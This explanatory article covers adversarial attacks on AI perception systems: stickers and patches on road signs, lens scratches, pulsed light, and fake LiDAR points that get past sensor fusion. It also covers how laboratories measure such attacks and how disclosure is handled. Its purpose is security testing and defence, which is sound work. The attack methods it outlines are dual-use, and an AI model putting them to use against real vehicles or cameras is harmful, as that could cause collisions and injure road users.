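# Simulating attacks on AI perception systems in the laboratory in order to protect them

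## What it means to attack a perception system in the laboratory

Cars, drones, robots and surveillance cameras rely on AI to interpret what their sensors record. Security researchers attack these systems under controlled conditions to learn how they fail and what would protect them. A car can identify an obstacle correctly and still misjudge where it is. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a plain pattern of black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, which may lead to an unexpected manoeuvre or a collision. Many machines estimate an object's distance by measuring how far it shifts between the images from two cameras, since nearer objects shift more. Several shifts fit a row of identical stripes about equally well, and the software may pick the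 wrong one.

The stripes exploit a weakness in the machine's perception system, meaning the sensors and AI models that turn light, laser returns or heat into a description of the surroundings. Putting them up is a physical attack because the attacker manipulates the scene, the light or the sensor without access to the software. Some teams attack a model built for research, while others attack a deployed system, meaning one that a company sells or that people already use. How much a result matters outside the laboratory depends a good deal on which kind of target the team attacked.

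*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) assumes an attacker whose main aim is to mislead the perception software, without needing to blind the camera completely. Misleading data is harder to defend against because a black image is an obvious fault, whereas a pedestrian who appears ten metres too far away looks like ordinary data.

### Early history

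The field grew out of work on digital images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this finding pivotal. At first researchers edited the image file itself. Around 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed the prints and ran the photographs through the original model, while Mahmood Sharif and colleagues put a computed pattern on glasses that deceived face recognition. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) points out that both teams' settings left out changes in brightness, viewing angle and distance. By 2018 Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had put printed stickers on stop signs, and Sitawarin's team had printed whole signs and driven past them with a camera on a vehicle. The models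 in those experiments are long out of date, so the results give little evidence about current cars.

### From the scene to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign at dusk, a printed sticker on the sign has to work despite everything between the sign and the car's AI model. An attacker can interfere at any point along that path.

Most physical attacks take place in the scene that the camera records. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) lists patches on signs or vehicles, posters, 3D-printed objects and engineered shadows. An attacker can also shine extra light into the camera as the car drives by, without changing any objects.

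The light then passes through the lens. In *Scratched Lenses*, the attacker makes a small scratch on the front of the camera. When a suitable bright light comes into view, the scratch smears it into a streak, which biases the depth estimate. The attacker needs some unattended time with the car but can be far away when the error occurs. The scratch travels with the car, whereas a doctored sign affects only the traffic at one spot. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) reports on research in Munich into another attack at this stage, an inconspicuous film over the sensors that can cause serious accidents.

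A camera's image sensor converts light into numbers, and each pixel has a maximum value. Once pixels reach it, differences in brightness are lost and details disappear into a bright patch, as Kellerhoff explains in *Notbremsassistenten* (2026). A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas, but noise can then obscure the dark ones. An attacker can saturate the pixels with a strong lamp, though not easily from far away, because the power needed to blind a camera increases steeply with distance. *GhostImage* (2020) classifies attacks on the camera itself separately from attacks that change the object and attacks that alter the picture after the camera has captured it.

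The next stage is image processing. Cameras with high dynamic range merge several exposures into one picture so that headlights and dark coats are both visible, and this merging can also be attacked. In *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (2026), the security blogger Denis Laskov describes one such experiment, in which rapidly pulsing light made the cameras produce dark, overly bright or distorted pictures.

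An AI model receives the image only at this point. The sign recogniser that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked worked in two stages. A detector looked for regions shaped like a traffic sign. A neural network then assigned each region a confidence score for every sign it knew, and the system accepted the top label only if its score passed a threshold. An adversarial pattern (a sticker, print or image computed to make an AI model err) therefore had to get through the detector and also score highly for the wrong sign. The system would have rejected a pattern that merely confused the network, because its top score would have been too low.

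Cars act on detections that tracking software has linked from frame to frame, so a brief error often disappears. But the software also keeps information from earlier frames, which an attacker can exploit. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes an attack that disturbed only scattered frames and caused long-term tracking failures.

Many cars then compare the camera's output with that of other sensors, such as LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Combining several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings is called sensor fusion. According to Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026), Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine sensors. Fusion catches crude attacks. If fake laser returns show an obstacle where the camera shows empty road, the software can discard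 them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a way around this check. A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so the researchers placed their fake laser points in the same direction as a real object but at another distance. Both sensors still seemed to agree, and the software again put a real object in the wrong place. All eight algorithms tested were vulnerable, including ones that used fusion.

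At the end of the path, planning software decides what to do, and the car brakes or steers. Li and colleagues warn that perception errors propagate and grow along the way. But a stop sign misread for two frames doesn't change what the car does if the tracker drops the error or the car was already going to stop for the vehicle in front. Researchers therefore distinguish a model-level effect, an error in one AI model's output, from a system-level effect, a change in what the whole machine does.

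### The steps of an experiment

The team first chooses a target, which may be anything from one AI model to a complete car. It then writes a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In *DARTS*, the imagined attacker wanted the recogniser to report one particular wrong sign. Researchers call this a targeted attack, and it is harder than causing just any error. The attacker could put a printed sign by the road but could not touch the car.

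Building the attack is usually a matter of optimisation. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, x is the original image, δ the change to it and F the AI model. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

D(F(x), F(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are and ε limits the size of the change, so that people do not notice it. A solution to this problem often fails once someone prints it, because the camera never records exactly the image in the computer. Sitawarin's team dealt with this by varying brightness, perspective and size at random during the computation, which favours patterns that work under many conditions over patterns that work perfectly under one.

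The team first records how the system behaves without the attack. If a recogniser already misses one sign in ten under normal conditions, a missed sign during the attack is weak evidence that the attack worked. The team then repeats the same runs, changing only the presence of the attack, and records the reaction. *DARTS* moved from computer tests to drive-by tests, in which a camera on a moving vehicle fed pictures of printed signs to the recogniser. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached, exceeded 90 per cent in the drive-by tests. This was a model-level effect, since the recogniser was the researchers' own and controlled no brakes.

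Finding the cause takes further runs, such as a control with a meaningless print of the same size and colours. If this print works as well as the computed pattern, the computation added nothing and the sign has just become hard to read.

Once researchers have identified a cause, they can propose a defence and test again. A common proposal is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images, labelled with the right answers, in the model's training data. Sitawarin and colleagues tried their signs on models trained this way. Signs that started out as logos or other images from outside the training data beat the defence more often than altered traffic signs did. The defence had prepared the models for a different family of attacks. A retest that only repeated the old attack would have missed this, so a serious retest includes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the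 defence.

### White-box and black-box access

The threat model must specify how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's inner workings, including the AI model's structure and learned parameters, and can calculate how each change to the image will affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Guo and colleagues call partial knowledge grey-box, and they allow the black-box attacker to feed in images and observe the answers. *DARTS* used a stricter black-box setting in which the attacker cannot do this. The researchers computed their signs on their own model and relied on the same signs fooling a different model, which they often do. "Black-box" can therefore describe attackers of quite different strength, so the label alone does not show how realistic an experiment is.

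Most work in the literature is white-box. Of the 29 attacks that Li and colleagues list in their overview of visual perception, 20 are labelled white-box and 15 are purely digital. The labels are coarse, and *DARTS* is listed as white-box although it tested both white-box and black-box attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access by arguing that an attacker could buy or rent the car, collect its answers to many images and train a close copy of its model. This is plausible for a standalone sign recogniser but less so for a complete car, which has no easy way to input images and does not report its confidence scores.

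Honest testers face the same obstacle. With a research model, they can read the score for every label and rerun one sign under a hundred random variations, as Sitawarin's team did. A deployed system runs closed software that exposes few internal signals, so the tester often learns only whether the car braked, when, and how hard. A late reaction might come from an overexposed image, a wrong label, or a planner designed to delay braking until detection is more certain, and the tester can't distinguish these causes from the side of the track. The manufacturer may also update the software between two test days, so a result applies to the version running at the time, and another team may be unable to repeat it.

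### Attack tests and ordinary safety tests

Perception systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. In October 2026 the German automobile club ADAC published a night-time test of automatic emergency braking in six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. According to mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026), every car also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car. ADAC modelled the runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but determined a separate reference speed for each car, so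 the results cannot be used to rank the cars.

If someone had chosen the clothing to cause a crash, this would have been a physical attack. Safety testers pick situations that occur by themselves, such as a road worker at night, and measure how well the car copes. Attack testers instead assume an opponent who searches for the worst case and tries again when something fails. The results of the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable. A 90 per cent success rate for a sign computed to fool the car does not show how often the car misreads signs on an ordinary drive, and a good safety test result is weak evidence that the car would withstand a deliberate attack.

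In both kinds of test, it is hard to identify the cause of a failure from outside the system. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensor hardware, and thinks updates might solve many of the problems. Kellerhoff considers overexposed camera images a plausible mechanism but stresses that ADAC's published results do not prove it. He also notes that glare from a vest does not dazzle radar.

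An older American test suggests that brightness is at most a partial explanation. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports repeated runs at 25 miles per hour with three 2023 models and a dummy in various outfits. On an unlit road with low beams, the Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by an average of 30 per cent for a dummy in black and 53 per cent for one in a highly reflective jacket, but it did not slow at all for one with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. If glare alone were the cause, the Mazda should also have slowed less for the jacket than for black clothing. The Honda CR-V did not slow for the jacket or the strips under any lighting, while the Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The IIHS could not establish why the Honda and the Mazda struggled with the strips. When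 ADAC ran its own trials nearly two years later, the prescribed test scenarios still did not cover such clothing.

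## Why testers need to know how attackers work

A camera can handle almost every fault that is likely to occur by chance and still fail when an attacker chooses the fault. A simple calculation shows roughly how much the two cases can differ.

### Random noise and chosen changes

Imagine a classifier that decides whether a grey image of 10,000 pixels contains a stop sign. The classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

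s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The model classifies the image as a stop sign if the score s is above zero. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and every pixel changes by one brightness level, which nobody would notice.

If the change is random noise, each pixel independently has an equal chance of going up or down. Each one moves the score by 1 in either direction, and most of these steps cancel out. The standard deviation of the total of n such steps is √n, so 10,000 pixels typically move the score by about √10,000 = 100. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Every step then lowers the score, so it drops by 10,000. That is 100 times as far as with random noise, although no pixel has changed by more.

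Now suppose that a picture of a stop sign has a score of 500. To cause an error, noise would have to lower the score by five times its typical effect, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. A laboratory could test a million noisy copies of this picture and would probably see no errors. But an attacker could cause one by changing only about 500 pixels, one in 20, by a single level each.

Real systems differ from the example in three ways. First, their weights may be unequal. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio for a fixed change per pixel, whereas with unequal weights a few heavily weighted pixels dominate both totals and the ratio shrinks. Second, real disturbances are less random than coin tosses. Fog or glare changes neighbouring pixels together, so their effects cancel less, and in an unlucky scene they can move the score much further than noise would. Third, an attacker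 with a sticker controls only part of the picture but can change that part a lot. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by 25 levels each can move the score as far as changing all 10,000 pixels by one level.

The biggest simplification is treating neural networks as linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that roughly the same gap, √d for an image made up of d numbers, also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat. For the photographs in their experiments, √d was about 400. They also showed that an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen ways of altering the image needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that would work without that restriction. If m is 1 per cent of d, the factor is only 10. They tested the formula on four pairings of a network with an image collection,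 using 1,000 images for each, and the average results were within 10 per cent of its predictions. Those networks are old, and the formula may not fit current ones as closely.

*Security of AI-Systems* (2022), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, covers only deliberate attacks and recommends analyzing natural disturbances separately.

### Two threat models for one camera

The attacker in the calculation knew every weight in the model, but few real attackers would. A laboratory therefore has to decide which attacker it is testing against before it chooses which attacks to try. Here are two invented threat models for the same car's sign-reading camera.

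| | Passer-by with a sticker | Expert who owns the same car |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Any error, in any car that comes past | One particular error, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, in this model of car |
| Knows | That cars read signs with AI | The exact hardware and software version and, after long work, perhaps the AI model itself |
| Can reach | The sign, for a minute | The sign, and a private car for as many trials as needed |
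| Can spend | A few euros and an evening | Thousands of euros and several months |

To simulate the passer-by, the laboratory has to try cheap materials such as blank paper and tape, or a ready-made pattern computed for a different AI model. It should place them carelessly, as the passer-by would, and vary the position from run to run. Because the passer-by gets no feedback and can't improve the sticker, the laboratory should measure how often a first attempt works on cars approaching at ordinary speeds and angles. It should exclude any pattern it has refined on the camera being tested.

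The laboratory has to do much more to simulate an expert attacker. It has to take the camera unit apart or train a close copy of its model, compute attack patterns for that model, try them on the car and refine them over many rounds. If the manufacturer has added a defence, the laboratory must also design adaptive attacks against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows why this extra work matters. It describes attacks tailored to nine defences that a leading AI conference had just accepted, and these attacks circumvented seven of them. For this threat model, the laboratory should report the best attack it found and the hours and trials it took.

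The two threat models can lead to opposite but correct verdicts on the same camera. The Federal Office for Information Security lists features that increase or reduce the risk to an AI system. It rates a single query as low risk and unlimited queries as high risk, and treats a system that reveals only its decision as safer than one that reveals its full output. The expert's car has features of both kinds, since its owner can test it without limit but sees only what the car does.

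An attack's success can depend considerably on how much the attacker knows. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They consider white-box attacks impractical against the average company, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm, but they make an exception for products that customers can take home and reverse-engineer. A car is such a product, so it is more reasonable to assume an expert attacker for a car than for a bank's fraud detector.

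### Evidence on real attackers

Ideally, laboratories would choose threat models from records of what attackers have done. The best-known collection is ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The September 2025 version contained 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That version also introduced three grades of evidence for attack techniques. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that a hostile party has used it in a real incident. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, counts 57 case studies and calls them all "real-world", although some are exercises. MITRE describes an expansion towards language models and AI agents, so much of the recent growth has little to do with cameras.

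Physical attacks on perception are rare in these records. Only one of the 11 entries in MITRE's early list, *Case Studies Page*, has a title that describes a physical attack. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a page based on ATLAS data, explains that MITRE's own testers carried out this attack on a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB also lists the general technique of using physical objects, laser pointers or lamps against a sensor. The technique's grade is "demonstrated", which by MITRE's definition means that ATLAS has no confirmed case of a hostile party using it.

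Criminals have deceived face recognition on a large scale by bypassing the camera. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfake video to pass the identity check of a government tax system, and Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at 77 million dollars. According to PromptRiskDB, the fraudsters fed in the video through a virtual camera app. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a similar case since contributed by the security company iProov, whose own testers replaced the camera's live feed in software. Both cases suggest that an attacker who can bypass the camera has little reason to fool it, but a passer-by cannot bypass the camera in somebody else's car.

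A second collection, the AI Incident Database, contains reports of harm from AI systems in general. Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors reported in February 2023 that they had searched it for incidents caused by adversarial examples (inputs altered to make an AI model err) and found none.

The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If a car ran a stop sign because of a sticker, the police would see what looked like an ordinary accident, and nobody would know to report an attack unless someone had kept the sign and the camera's images. Some people outside laboratories do try such attacks. Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (August 2026) reported on a Toyota Yaris covered in a pattern meant to confuse AI image recognition, though the only evidence that the pattern worked is its maker's word.

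### Whether attackers compute gradients

Many laboratory attacks rely on the gradient, a list of how strongly each pixel affects the AI model's output. In the linear example, the gradient is the list of weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against laboratory attacks a low priority.

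Their main evidence comes from a security company's detector for phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Apruzzese and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest more closely and found decades-old tricks. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get fake pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first.

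Phishing is a poor model for attacks on cars in one respect, because a fraudster can send out thousands of pages and lose nothing when most of them fail, whereas someone who wants to put a sticker on a road sign has to go there in person. But both would presumably choose an easy method over a hard one, and an attacker can cover a stop sign with a bin bag without doing any mathematics.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that attackers may not use gradients, but assumes that they could run much the same search by making random changes and keeping the best. With the linear classifier, an attacker who can see the score could change one pixel at a time and would know the sign of every weight after 10,000 trials, which is all the gradient would have revealed. The attacker could use fewer trials by dividing the picture into 100 blocks and brightening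 or darkening each as a whole. If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, 100 trials are enough to move the score by about 800, eight times as far as typical noise does. A car does not display its score, however, and the search takes far longer without it.

Gradients help a laboratory quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by trial and error. It is still unclear whether any attacker has done so. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still cited their work for the absence of any known case.

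Surveys of practitioners support the same conclusion, though they measure preparation rather than attacks. Raff and colleagues note that only 6 of 28 companies in a 2020 survey were ready to assign staff to making their AI models robust. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasts more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90 per cent of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. The 90 per cent figure may well come from the same small sample. The 28 companies belonged to 11 industries, so the survey gives little indication of what carmakers in particular think.

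### The objection that nobody carries out these attacks

This evidence gives critics a strong case. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real attacks on AI, most of them from ATLAS. Criminals stole money in only one, the Chinese tax fraud, and the reviewers think fingerprints or in-person registration would have done much to prevent it. Another case was a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition. The patch worked much less well on models it wasn't made for, and a strange sticker on a hat draws attention to a wearer who wants to avoid it.

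They also calculate when a more robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of its predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary error, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model pays off only if

z < A × p.

With an accuracy of 95 per cent and one attack in every 100 predictions, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. That attack rate would be unrealistically high for a car. At one attack in 100,000 predictions, the permitted loss is about a thousandth of a percentage point, and hardly any defence keeps the loss that small.

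The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, their equation allows a loss of about 0.94 points even at one attack in 100,000. A large difference in cost is plausible because most of a camera's ordinary errors disappear within a few frames, while an attacker aims for the one that causes a crash. However, nobody has good figures for p or the costs, so the formula is mainly useful for identifying which data are missing.

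Some of the researchers who build the attacks accept part of the objection. Miroslav Pajic of Duke University was on the team that used fake laser points to make a real object appear at the wrong distance. In Duke University's *WARNING* (2022), he sees little risk that somebody will set up lasers to trick individual cars on the motorway. The risk is much greater in war, where a single vehicle can be a valuable target, or if hackers use software to insert the false points into many cars at once. RAND, an American research institute, argues that in armed conflict both sides' AI systems will fail, probably often, and that the side that reacts faster gains an advantage. An army that has never seen its drones fail in the laboratory is therefore at a disadvantage.

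Physical attacks are also harder to carry out than research papers make them look. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to repeat a published white-box attack that puts printed patches on traffic signs. On a computer, their version had a success rate of 75 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the original. When they varied the images in ways that the attack's creators had not planned for, the rate fell to 55 per cent. A combined change of colour, brightness, rotation and perspective reduced it to 7 per cent. With a real stop sign in the laboratory, a small movement of the camera could decide whether the attack worked. Despite their expertise in both AI and security, they did not manage to produce reliable patches in the limited time they had. They concluded that such an attack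 on a real road would take considerable money and knowledge. Published attacks have also had little success against some commercially available cars.

These are reasons not to treat every laboratory attack as an imminent danger, but they are weaker reasons not to run the tests. A carmaker can't wait for an incident to learn how its camera fails, because by then the cars will be on the road. Attackers also change their methods when the easy ones stop working. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the AI itself to eventually become the cheapest option if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers. They also defend the research for what it reveals about how AI models learn.

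The objection is stronger against the choice of tests. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that the vast majority of studies attack a standalone neural network. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against AI or defences against such attacks. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working hours. Without such figures, a manufacturer can't tell which attacks a passer-by could carry out and which need an expert. Hamon and Junklewitz mention that random alterations to a sign might do as much harm as a computed patch, which a laboratory could check by trying random alterations first.

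### The dispute over publication

A second objection is that a paper describing how to fool a camera is available to anyone, including people who would never have thought of the attack themselves. About half of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code.

The experience at the Joint Research Centre suggests that a paper and its code are often not enough to reproduce an attack. Hamon and Junklewitz had both, yet they had to fix faults in the code and work out settings that the paper did not mention, and the printed patches still failed when the camera moved. This difficulty is only moderately reassuring, because they tested just one attack. They also welcome standard software libraries that let people without specialist knowledge run such attacks, and these libraries help attackers as well as honest testers.

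Secrecy has drawbacks too. The missing settings also slowed down two people who wanted to assess the risk for the public. Apruzzese and colleagues want more code released because mistakes in experiments otherwise go unnoticed. Manufacturers can also learn from published attacks on other products. One of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed was an attack on the antivirus program Cylance, in which researchers made harmful files look harmless by adding text that the program treated as a sign of safety. Others had described the same trick against spam filters in 2005, and defences against it had been in print for years, but the company had apparently missed it.

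Researchers usually compromise by telling the manufacturer privately and leaving time for a repair before they publish. Raff and colleagues classify three of their eight cases, including Cylance, as weaknesses that outsiders reported and the companies then acted on. A team can also give the manufacturer every detail and publish only the finding, but then other researchers can't check it.

Advance notice works best when one company can fix the fault with an update, which is often not the case for perception systems. A weakness in a type of camera may affect a dozen brands, so researchers have to work out whom to tell, and the weakness becomes harder to keep secret with each company they tell. If the fault is in the lens or image sensor, new software may not fix it. Older cars may receive no updates at all, so publishing the weakness could put their owners at greater risk without giving them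 a fix.

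## How a system's reactions are recorded and analysed

A manufacturer that hears of an attack on its camera will want to know exactly what the researchers observed. "The car missed the sign" could mean that the AI model mislabelled the sign in a few images, that no symbol appeared on the dashboard, or that the car drove through a junction. A laboratory needs different records to support each finding.

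### What a laboratory can record

A team can usually record data at every stage of a research system, from the sensor to the brakes, but it can't access most of that data in a closed commercial car.

| Level | Record in a research system | What remains visible in a closed car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signal | Every image or laser return | Usually nothing, though a second camera beside the built-in one gives an approximation |
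| Model output | Label, position and confidence score for each object in each image | Nothing |
| Tracked objects | Which detections the software linked, and for how long | Sometimes a simplified drawing of nearby traffic on the display |
| Warnings to the driver | Symbol, text or sound, and its time | The same |
| Steering and braking | The software's commands and the car's movement | The movement |

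The records need a common clock. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error between two clocks can change which event seems to have come first.

Confidence scores are useful because they show when an attack nearly succeeded. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes tests of patches meant to hide people from a detector. For each patch, the researchers averaged the highest confidence score from every video frame. Suppose the detector reports a person whenever the score is above 0.5, and a patch lowers it from 0.9 to 0.55. If the team counted only missed people, they would record the same result for this patch as for a blank sheet.

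Testers cannot see such scores in cars whose software is closed to them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four popular car models and could judge the results only from the dashboard. The three models that recognised speed limits displayed a new limit only once the car was halfway past the sign, so the testers could not tell from the display when the camera had recognised it.

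### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a series of trials is

attack success rate = trials in which the attacker reached the goal / all trials.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) use this formula for targeted attacks. They point out that the rate can be zero even if the model misread every sign, as long as it never gave the reading the attacker wanted.

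A paper could truthfully report very different success rates for the same attack, depending on which goal it measures. Suppose a stop sign is in view for five seconds, and a sticker has a 50 per cent chance of hiding it in each second, independently of the others. The sticker then has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of hiding the sign at least once, but a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of hiding it for the whole approach. If the car would have stopped anyway in half of those cases, for instance behind another vehicle, the sticker causes an unsafe manoeuvre in under 2 per cent of approaches.

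In a real approach, the results from one second to the next are not independent. If the sticker worked throughout half of all approaches and not at all in the rest, the chance of hiding the sign at least once and the chance of hiding it throughout would both be 50 per cent. Some cars' software also stores a sign after it disappears from view, so it only needs to recognise the sign briefly.

An attack that hides a stop sign from the detector has a model-level effect, however long the sign stays hidden. It has a system-level effect only if it makes the car run the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed printed stop signs with published attack patterns from distances between 45 and 4 metres, ran the videos through object detectors and used the results to drive a simulated car. One attack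 on YOLO v2, an older detector, had an average success rate per frame of 71 per cent, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

The 71 per cent is an average over nine distance ranges. Wang and colleagues (2024) published the same figures for the closer ranges a year later, but their average stops at 30 metres and is only 57 per cent. It is lower because it leaves out the more distant views, in which the detector missed the sign every time.

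### Comparing the attack with harmless scenes

The detector also missed the distant sign when nobody had tampered with it. The detection rates in Wang and colleagues (2023) imply that YOLO v2 missed the clean sign in 66 per cent of frames, averaged in the same way. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the sign slightly more often with the sticker than without it. The sticker had a clear effect only within 10 metres, and most of the 71 per cent was due to the detector's usual difficulty with distant signs.

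*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) therefore subtracts the failure rate without the attack from the rate with it, and calls the difference the attack gain. In the YOLO v2 example, the attack gain is about 5 percentage points.

Teams also test a harmless object of the same size, because a clean scene is not a sufficient control. In the experiments on hiding people, the researchers attached a screen to life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so they could switch between a computed patch, random noise and a blank screen without moving anything. In earlier tests with patches inserted into photographs, random noise reduced the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 100 to 92, while the best computed patch reduced it to 16. With DETR, a detector of a different design, noise reduced average precision to 78 and the same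 computed patch reduced it to 51. Almost half of the patch's apparent effect on DETR could therefore have come from putting any busy pattern on a person.

The choice of harmless object can affect the result. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses grey, white and random-noise patches as controls, in case one of them happens to disturb the detector. The object's position also matters. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, put ordinary-looking stickers on images of signs and tested 11 neural networks. Up to five randomly placed stickers had little effect on accuracy, but two or three in the right places lowered accuracy on a children-crossing sign almost to zero. A fair control therefore has to cover the same part of the sign as the attack.

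### Repeating the test under other conditions

A single success rate can hide large differences between viewing conditions. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 pictures of each. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45 per cent of the pictures overall. From less than a metre away, they succeeded 63 per cent of the time when the camera was almost straight in front, but only 0.2 per cent at angles above 45 degrees. At the same steep angles from one to three metres away, the rate was 67 per cent. Beyond three metres, it was between 20 and 25 per cent. A laboratory that tested only one or two angles could have measured a rate far from the overall one. Yuan and Zhang recommend reporting an attack's operational envelope, the range of conditions in which it works, instead of one average.

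Changing one condition at a time helps a team find which conditions matter. When Hamon and Junklewitz did this on a computer with their traffic-sign patches, the patches' success rate fell from 70 per cent to 35 per cent in brighter images and to 23 per cent after a change of perspective. A car on the road would often encounter several of these changes at once, so a team also has to test combinations.

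Speed is harder to vary safely. Wang and colleagues (2024) drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, against about three seconds at 35 miles per hour. The sticker therefore had to hide the sign for seven times as long as on many roads, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. The team tested only on sunny afternoons and checked the brightness with a light meter, so their runs were comparable but did not show what would happen at dusk.

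The choice of AI model can matter as much as any of these conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues printed stop signs altered with inconspicuous patterns, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. With one small network design, the attack succeeded in 100 per cent of cases when the network was trained on American signs and in less than 2 per cent when it was trained on German ones. They computed a separate pattern for each version, so the difference did not come from reusing a pattern made for another model.

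### How many trials are enough

Suppose an attack fails in all 20 trials. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual one-sided 95 per cent bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, the bound is about 14 per cent, so an attack that worked on one car in ten could easily fail 20 times in a row. A laboratory would need 59 trials without a success to bring the bound below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

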